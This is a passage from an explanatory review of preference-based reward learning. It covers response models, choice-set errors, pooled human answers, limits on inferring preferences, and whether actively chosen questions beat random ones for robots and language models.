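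Instead of fitting the model to people, a designer can try to get people to answer as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tried three ways of doing this in the same van game. They displayed each clip's summed reward or shortfall, trained people to calculate it, or changed the wording of the question. The table gives the share of answers that matched the target rule:

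| Change | Target rule | Control group | Group with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the value | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the value | Shortfall | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people | Shortfall | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch games | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train people, then switch games | Shortfall | 72.9% | 72.6% |
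| Reword the question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Shortfall | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, people's answers matched shortfall more often than summed reward, which supports the earlier study. Displaying the value worked well but requires knowing the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept. Training is more practical, although people seem to have tired from learning to calculate shortfall and then learning a second game.

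Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards summed reward, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a wording meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved answers towards shortfall instead. The training and wording studies had only nine or ten people per group, and their significance tests treated each answer as a separate observation, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

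Most of the changes also improved the learned reward, but training people to use summed reward did not, apparently because too few of the clips ended early. Answers that closely match the model are of limited use if the reward can't be identified from them under that model.

Such methods might steer people towards the answers a designer wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that they aim to change how people express their reward, not the reward itself. They also considered whether the training simply taught people the game's scoring better. If it had, they argue, the better-taught group's answers should have fitted both rules best, and no group's did. That argument is reasonable, but the concern about steering remains. Because the researchers assigned the reward, the experiments couldn't show whether training changes what people want for themselves.

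People trained to use summed reward rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for shortfall, so some were probably giving answers they didn't fully endorse. One check would be to learn a reward from trained people's answers about clips, then test how well it predicts untrained people's choices between complete trips, where the two rules agree.

### Options the person never considered

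A response model also has to specify which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

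The same thing can happen with options on a screen. Suppose the delivery robot offers a fast trip with features (4, 0), a careful one with (0, 4) and a steady one with (3, 3), but the steady trip is below the edge of the screen. The user picks the fast trip. If the three candidate rewards start out equally likely, the correct probabilities are 0.33 for "Balanced" and 0.65 for "Speed only". A program that treats the steady trip as rejected computes 0.18 and 0.80 instead.

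Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors with demonstrations on grids containing lava. When the person's best option was in both the real and assumed sets of options, assuming too few options tended to make the program overconfident, and assuming too many made it underconfident. They prove that the average harm is zero if the person would pick the same option from either set and both kinds of error are equally likely, because swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain.

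The worst errors occurred when the robot wrongly believed that the best option was available to the person, and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. For example, a person's only two routes might both cross a lot of lava, and the person takes the slightly better one. If the robot believes that shorter routes with less lava were available, the choice looks like the worst possible one. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long routes, the opposite of the truth. The average loss from this kind of error was 2.06 and the maximum was 24.7, while the loss from the two most similar kinds never exceeded 1.7.

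Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this worst case less likely. But assuming too large a set caused the peanut mistake. It also caused an error in another of their examples, where people considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed they had rejected a route that didn't, so it learned a poor reward. Checking which options the person noticed seems safer than assuming either a large or a small set.

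### Pooling answers from different people

Developers often combine answers from many people as if one person had given them all. Suppose two people have the same reward, but one answers with β = 4 and the other answers at random. On average, they choose the better option 74% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 75% of the time when they differ by 3. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to their combined answers gives estimated differences of 1.05 and 1.10, which are in the right order but give almost no information about the true sizes.

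Differences in values can cause worse errors. If half of users care only about speed and half only about clearance, their combined answers split evenly on a question that trades one for the other. The program will infer a Balanced user, although no such user exists. Pooling can also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 55% of people prefer A by 3 units and 45% prefer B by 10, on a scale shared by everyone. A preference of 10 units produces hardly more votes than a preference of 3, so A wins 52% of the answers even though the average reward is 2.85 units higher for B.

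If a program records who gave each answer and repeats a few questions for each person, it can begin to tell a divided group from an undecided one. When two options differ by 2 in reward for someone who cares only about speed, that person gives the same answer twice 79% of the time, whereas a Balanced person does so only half the time.

### When a less reliable person teaches more

Given each person's reliability, a program can choose whom to ask. Barnett and colleagues found that the most reliable person is often not the best choice, because someone who rarely errs reveals little about how large a difference in reward is.

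Consider two things the program might want to know about a pair of options, with both possibilities equally likely each time:

| What the program wants to know | Information from a person with β = 1 | Information from a person with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is A better by 2 or worse by 2? | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Is A better by 1 or by 3? | 0.072 bits | 0.009 bits |

The more reliable person's answers give twice as much information about which option is better, but the less reliable person's answers give eight times as much about the size of the difference.

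Barnett and colleagues tested this on a simulated restaurant recommender with three features and 21 people, whose β ranged from 0 to 4. For each randomly chosen question, the program asked the person whose answer should reduce its expected error most. Over 100 questions, this worked better than always asking the most reliable person or choosing someone at random. The program asked reliable people at first, then asked less reliable ones more often as its estimate became more certain.

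The simulation favoured the method because the program knew every β exactly and the mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry model. A program that can design its questions also has less reason to seek out careless people, because it can get the same benefit by asking careful people about more similar options. The probability of an answer depends on β multiplied by the difference in reward, so if the reward is linear, asking the β = 4 person about a pair with a quarter of the feature difference is as informative as asking the β = 1 person about the original pair.

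### Can behaviour separate a reward from mistakes?

All these corrections require some idea of what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't supply one. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward and planner explain them equally well:

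- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces these actions regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always chooses the worst action.

Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner ignores the reward. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because the planner can be wrong in those too.

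Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and planner, and show that the three absurd explanations are among the simplest available. A realistic account of human biases is probably much longer, though they argue for this rather than prove it. Reversing both the reward and the planner also hardly changes the length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite.

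In one example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob bets as if his is even stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. She makes the same move in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

Paul Christiano makes a related argument in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He argues that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knows how to work out what the person wants. Copying the person perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of which behaviour is mistaken, and predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't provide one. He accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving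 from one place to another, but doubts that they would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

### Does the argument apply to direct questions?

Answering a question is also behaviour, so the argument applies in principle. The Bradley–Terry formula even contains the reversed explanation:

σ(β × (R(A) − R(B))) = σ(−β × (−R(A) + R(B)))

A person with reward R who usually picks the better option gives the same answers as a person with reward −R who usually picks the worse one. Researchers exclude the second possibility by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, one that observations alone can't justify.

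Alice's call is ambiguous because she could have had several aims. If someone asks whether she would rather win or lose the hand, a program needs to assume only that she understands the question and usually answers honestly. That assumption is much weaker than assuming she plays poker well, and it rules out all three absurd explanations.

Suppose people choose between replies as if each extra paragraph were worth 0.5 points. They may value the extra detail at 0.5. They may also place no value on it but tend to mistake length for quality, or mildly dislike it but have an even stronger bias toward length. All three explanations predict the same answers to every comparison, so no number of comparisons can separate what people value from their bias.

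A researcher could ask people whether they meant to favour long replies, or give them more time and see whether they change their minds. Either would be useful evidence, but someone still has to decide which answer counts. Armstrong and Mindermann note that how people assess their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people sometimes revise their view of what is rational after hearing an argument. They add that people often agree about one another's mistakes, which suggests that humans share assumptions a program could use. Considered answers are probably a good enough standard for the delivery robot, but the problem is harder when a system must make better judgements than the people it learns from.

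### Detecting a wrong response model

Some wrong models can be detected from the answers. Asking the same questions more than once shows roughly what share of the answers a perfect reward would match. If that share is at least 95% and a learned reward matches only 70%, even after plenty of training, the learned reward is probably missing something the person cares about. This check can't reveal every omission. For example, the user who disliked noise gave exactly the answers that the wrong weight on speed predicted.

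Circular answers are another sign, but a single circle means little. Someone who finds three options equally good will produce one a quarter of the time by chance. A stronger test uses frequencies, because the Bradley–Terry model requires the odds to multiply:

odds of A over C = odds of A over B × odds of B over C

If a person picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the model predicts that they will pick A over C 84% of the time. If they actually pick A over C 60% of the time, that contradicts the model. With 50 answers to each of the three questions, the difference between the predicted and observed rates would typically be about 2.5 standard errors.

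*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which this rule fails and the fitted reward is misleading. People choose reply b over d 98% of the time and d over c 94% of the time, which under the rule would imply choosing b over c 99.9% of the time, but they do so only 36% of the time. When the example's four replies are divided into two groups, the average log-odds across the groups favour the first, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is higher on average for the second. The fit is also visibly bad, since it predicts that b beats d only about 57% of the time, rather than 98%.

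Prediction failures can be concentrated in one kind of question and barely affect the overall score. Suppose the noise-averse user answers 200 test questions, and in ten of them the faster trip is no louder. The learned reward agrees with about 73% of the other answers and 12% of those ten, so its overall score is 70%, which looks only slightly low. But the program predicts that the user will choose the faster trip in about three of the ten questions, and the user typically chooses it in nine. If the program's predictions were right, the user would choose it eight or more times in less than one in a thousand tests. Because the program doesn't measure noise, someone would have to find the pattern by looking at the most surprising answers or grouping the answers by scene.

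Researchers can also fit rival response models and compare their predictions on held-out answers, as Knox and colleagues did. A difference in loss of only 0.05 per answer, added up over 1,812 answers, favours the shortfall rule by odds of more than 10³⁰ to 1 if the answers are independent. Answers from the same person aren't fully independent, so the real evidence is weaker. The model that predicts better can also still be a poor description of how people answer.

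If a person makes even one choice that the robot considered impossible, that proves, without any statistical test, that the robot's assumptions about the person's options are wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default policy.

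## How many answers well-chosen questions save

A selection rule uses the response model to predict which questions will get informative answers, so a wrong response model can lead it to choose uninformative ones. Researchers use random questions, which need no predictions, as the standard comparison. If random questions take 1,000 answers to reach a given level of error and chosen ones take 600, choosing saves 40% of the answers. The percentage depends on the level of error, because the two methods can have very different errors after 100 answers and the same error after 1,000.

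### Early results with neural networks

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system learned rewards for eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. It trained three reward networks, drew ten times as many pairs of short video clips as it needed, and asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most.

Christiano and colleagues tested their rule of choosing questions by disagreement against random choice. A program with access to the true reward correctly answered 700 questions per robotics task and 5,500 per game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement gave worse results than random choice. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation and suggested estimating the expected value of each answer instead.

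The timing of the questions also mattered. When they all came at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Random questions are a stronger baseline than they may seem because, when spread over the whole of training, they use clips of the policy's current behavior and so avoid much of this problem.

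Longer clips helped more per question than shorter ones. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several simulated teachers with conflicting preferences, reports a similar result. Picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed worked modestly better than picking at random, but the amount of behaviour shown in each question mattered significantly more.

### Questions that take two minutes each

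Choosing questions well matters more when each answer takes longer to get. Someone helping to tune an exoskeleton, a powered frame that assists the body's movements, has to try each setting before judging it. Park and Collins (2026) simulate this kind of problem in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* and allow two minutes per question.

The simulated robot has eight adjustable settings, which affect eight measured outcomes, such as how much energy the person uses. The program must learn both how the settings affect this person's outcomes and how much the person values each outcome. It models the reward with a Gaussian process. For each question, the person compares a new combination of settings with the previous one, so they need to try only one new combination per answer.

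The researchers simulated 30 users and measured how often the learned reward picked the wrong option in new pairs, with easy and hard pairs equally represented. They estimated how many answers each rule needed to bring this error down to 10%:

| Selection rule | Answers needed | Saving | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | – | 31.9 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 41% | 18.8 hours |
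| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 57% | 13.8 hours |

Information gain here is calculated as if a setting will produce its predicted outcome. Early predictions are poor, so the person may judge a quite different outcome. Boundary lookahead accounts for this. It first finds a set of settings for which the person's preference is still in doubt and the prediction of the outcome could still improve. For each setting it might try next, it then simulates the outcome and the answer, updates both models, and calculates how much this would reduce what is left to learn about the settings in that set.

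The choice of target mattered even more than the choice of questions. When the test included only pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 answers instead of 413. A user who doesn't mind mistakes between options with nearly equal rewards could therefore finish in under two hours.

Information gain did worse than random choice on the easiest pairs and needed more answers at the highest number of outcomes tested. Park and Collins suggest that when there are many outcomes, information gain tends to select questions from regions with little data, where plausible rewards disagree only because they extrapolate differently. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage in both cases.

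When users' answers were noisy, every rule for selecting questions needed more answers, but the relative advantage of selecting questions over asking random ones grew. The simulated users picked the worse option 24% of the time when the rewards differed by 0.02, and 0.23% of the time when they differed by 0.08. Unlike random selection, information gain can separate questions whose answers are hard to predict because the program has too little information about the user's reward function from those that are hard to predict because the user is torn between the options.

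With a linear reward, the error levelled off above 10%, so no number of answers would have reached the target and a selection rule could not have saved any. Leaving out outcomes that users cared about also increased the error sharply, while including irrelevant ones did only modest harm.

No real person has yet used the method. By default, the simulated users had the kind of smooth reward function that the program assumes. Park and Collins tried three other kinds of reward function, and the error after 1,000 answers stayed between 6.4% and 7.7%. But that test didn't include random questions, so it doesn't show whether well-chosen questions would save as many answers with those reward functions.

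### Sixty questions for a neural network

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compares chosen and random questions for five ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. Its own method, PreferenceEKF, avoids tracking thousands of parameters. It trains the network briefly on eight answers and finds the 200 main directions in which the parameters move. It then keeps a bell-shaped distribution over positions along those directions and updates it after every answer with an extended Kalman filter, a tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The program can draw 100 networks from this distribution to calculate information gain.

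The researchers ran all five methods on 12 simulated control tasks. In each run, the program asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000, and a simulated user answered roughly 5% to 15% of them wrongly. The score was the log-probability that the learned reward gave to new answers, summarised over the whole learning curve. The table shows how much each method's score rose when it chose questions by information gain instead of at random:

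| Method | Gain from choosing | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Chosen questions were not significantly better than random ones for two of the five methods, including the paper's own. The ensemble gained the most from choosing, but it still scored 0.05 below PreferenceEKF when both used chosen questions. Since choosing added only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's score, PreferenceEKF with random questions would beat the ensemble with chosen ones by about 0.04. In these tasks, using a better method to learn from the answers improved scores more than choosing better questions did.

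The rule for choosing questions also mattered. When questions were chosen by disagreement between networks or by the entropy of the predicted answer, the two best methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling, did no better than with random questions. Entropy was the weakest rule overall. It favours questions with unpredictable answers, even when the answers are unpredictable only because the person has no preference.

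The paper then tests the methods on answers from real people, which another team had crowdsourced. None of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. The paper suggests that the crowd held several sets of preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. That is plausible, but careless answers or a wrong response model could also explain the results.

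### Language models

After Gleave and Irving found no benefit from choosing comparisons by uncertainty in 2022, several groups tried new selection rules. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, worked with direct preference optimization. This method trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the change in a reply's probability as the reward:

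reward = b × log(probability now / probability before training)

where b is a constant. Their rule asks about the pairs of replies whose rewards differ most, which is the opposite of looking for close calls. If the judge disagrees with such a confident ranking, the correction changes the model a lot.

GPT-4 answered the questions and judged the results. The researchers trained one model of about 800 million parameters to write positive film reviews and another to summarise Reddit posts. After 256 answers about reviews, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 82% of the time with chosen questions and 76% with random ones. Interpolation between the published results suggests that random questions would need about 450 answers to reach 82%, so choosing the questions saved about 43% of the answers. By 512 answers, the saving had fallen to about 27%. For summaries, choosing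 the questions raised the preference rate by one to four percentage points. It made no difference in the first 128 answers for either task, because the model had not yet learned anything about the judge's preferences.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used real people's answers. They argue that earlier attempts failed partly because language-model developers need large batches of questions, and information gain fills a batch with near-copies. Their rule adds a bonus for variety:

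score = information gain + b × variety of the prompts

The bonus is higher for a prompt that is far from its neighbours in the language model's features, and it falls as the program picks other prompts nearby. The program recalculates the bonus after every pick, which takes little compute, but updates the information gain only after people have answered the whole batch. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model estimates the uncertainty.

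This rule needed 33% fewer answers than random choice on summaries of Reddit posts and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. People had already compared all the summaries, and the program received only the answers it requested.

Other methods choose which replies the language model should write, instead of picking from a finished dataset. Melo and colleagues describe two of these methods. Dwaracherla and colleagues use double Thompson sampling, which draws plausible reward functions at random and compares replies that do well under them. Das and colleagues choose pairs using confidence intervals that account for both replies. New replies need new judgments, so these experiments tend to rely on simulated judges.

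*Random Is Hard to Beat* ran an experiment similar to Muldrew and colleagues' with newer models. It used a version of their rule that first selects the prompts with the most unpredictable replies from the model, then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in reward. The models had up to 7 billion parameters, and the judges ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. Compared with random selection, the rule did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model, and one model did worse with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

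The paper offers two explanations. The first is that the model writes new replies throughout training, so random pairs are already varied and relevant. The second is that modern language models learn so much in pretraining that comparisons mostly adjust their style, which leaves little for a selection rule to improve.

Choosing the questions did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, in training for harmlessness. Its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random questions and one of the judges, because some runs collapsed, but barely changed with chosen questions. The judges' verdicts can also be misleading. With the weakest judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over ten points of benchmark accuracy.

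Other results from 2026 are more favourable, including those of Melikidze and colleagues and of Zhao and Jun.

### What determines the saving

The experiments differ in who answered, what the program had to learn and how the researchers measured success:

| Study | Who answered | What the program learned | Measure | Effect of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A program that knew the true reward | Neural networks | True reward collected | Worse on some tasks |
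| Park and Collins | Simulated users | A smooth function of eight outcomes | Errors on new pairs | 41% or 57% fewer answers |
| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | Simulated users, then a crowd | Networks with two layers of 64 units | Probability given to new answers | Significant gain for three of five methods, none with the crowd |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | Language models with about 800 million parameters | Wins judged by GPT-4 | About 27% to 43% fewer answers on reviews |
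| Melo and colleagues | Real people | Small networks on a frozen language model | Probability given to new answers | 33% and 68% fewer answers |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Reward models and GPT-5 | Language models with up to 7 billion parameters | Wins and benchmark accuracy | No consistent gain |

Better predictions don't always lead to better behaviour. In PreferenceEKF, policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all the methods, even though the methods differed clearly in how well they predicted answers.

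In an ideal case, the saving can be far larger than any in the table. Suppose the delivery robot needs to know only how much clearance a person would give up for one unit of speed. That amount is between 0 and 1, and the person always answers correctly. Each well-chosen question halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth. Random questions would take about 2,000 answers to narrow it as much on average.

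Human mistakes remove most of this advantage. Near the right trade-off, the two options are almost equally good, so the person is close to guessing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers, whether the questions are chosen or random. Choosing the questions only reduces the number of answers needed by a constant factor. Savings of 33% and 68% mean that each answer to a chosen question is worth about 1.5 and 3.1 answers to random questions, respectively.

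The number of answers saved depends on how varied the pool of questions is. Suppose the delivery robot can ask about feature differences of (2, −2), (4, −4) and (2, 2), whose answers would initially give 0.32, 0.58 and 0.01 bits. A random question gives 0.30 bits on average, so choosing the best one nearly doubles the information. If every question in the pool were like (4, −4), choosing among them would gain nothing. Random choice does worst when informative questions are rare.

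The program also needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested this on a simulated running robot by varying the number of answers the program received before it began choosing questions by how much its networks disagreed. With 50 initial answers, the robot scored 41.6, compared with 34.2 when questions were chosen at random. The advantage was smaller with 25, probably because the networks had learned too little for their disagreement to be informative. It was also smaller with 100, which were probably enough to learn a good reward without selecting questions.

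For language models, *RewardUQ* points out that most earlier work started from general-purpose models and would have benefited from using models already trained as reward models. Some of the failures to beat randomly chosen questions may therefore reflect poor uncertainty estimates. But good estimates aren't enough, since PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and still gained almost nothing from choosing its questions.

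Having few relevant features helps because a few answers can then rule out most of the possible rewards. With many features, almost everything about the reward is uncertain at first, and the program's scores are a poor guide to which question will be useful. Melo and colleagues' bonus for variety is one way around this problem, since it doesn't depend on what the reward model has learned so far.

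Finally, the response model has to fit the people who answer. The crowdsourced test suggests that a program can lose the whole benefit of choosing its questions when it models many people as one person. Bıyık and colleagues' studies with real people compared two selection rules, so they don't measure the saving over random questions.

### What choosing costs

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, each cycle of questions and training took about 20 times as long with the paper's selection rule as with random choice. Choosing questions added much less time in PreferenceEKF, which ran for 12.1 minutes with chosen questions and 9.9 minutes with random ones.

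Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much money or effort each answer takes. Christiano and colleagues estimated that giving 5,000 answers about an Atari game took five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing for one training run cost about $25. Halving the number of answers would have saved only $18. For someone trying exoskeleton settings, boundary lookahead would save 18 hours of physical effort, which could justify a lot of computation.

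Chosen questions can also take longer to answer, especially when they are selected because the options seem almost equally good. If each question chosen by information gain took the exoskeleton user twice as long to answer as a random one, the 41% saving in answers would become an 18% increase in time. Researchers usually count answers, so their results may overstate how much work chosen questions save.

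Answers to questions chosen using one model may be less useful for training another. The questions concentrate on what the first model was uncertain about, and the second may be uncertain about other things. Within a single system, Park and Collins found that questions chosen for their information about the reward were less useful than random questions for learning how the robot's settings affected the person's body. Boundary lookahead, which considers both the reward model and the model of those effects, did as well as random choice. A developer who expects to replace the reward model later could choose some of the questions at random, so that they don't depend on what the current model is uncertain about.
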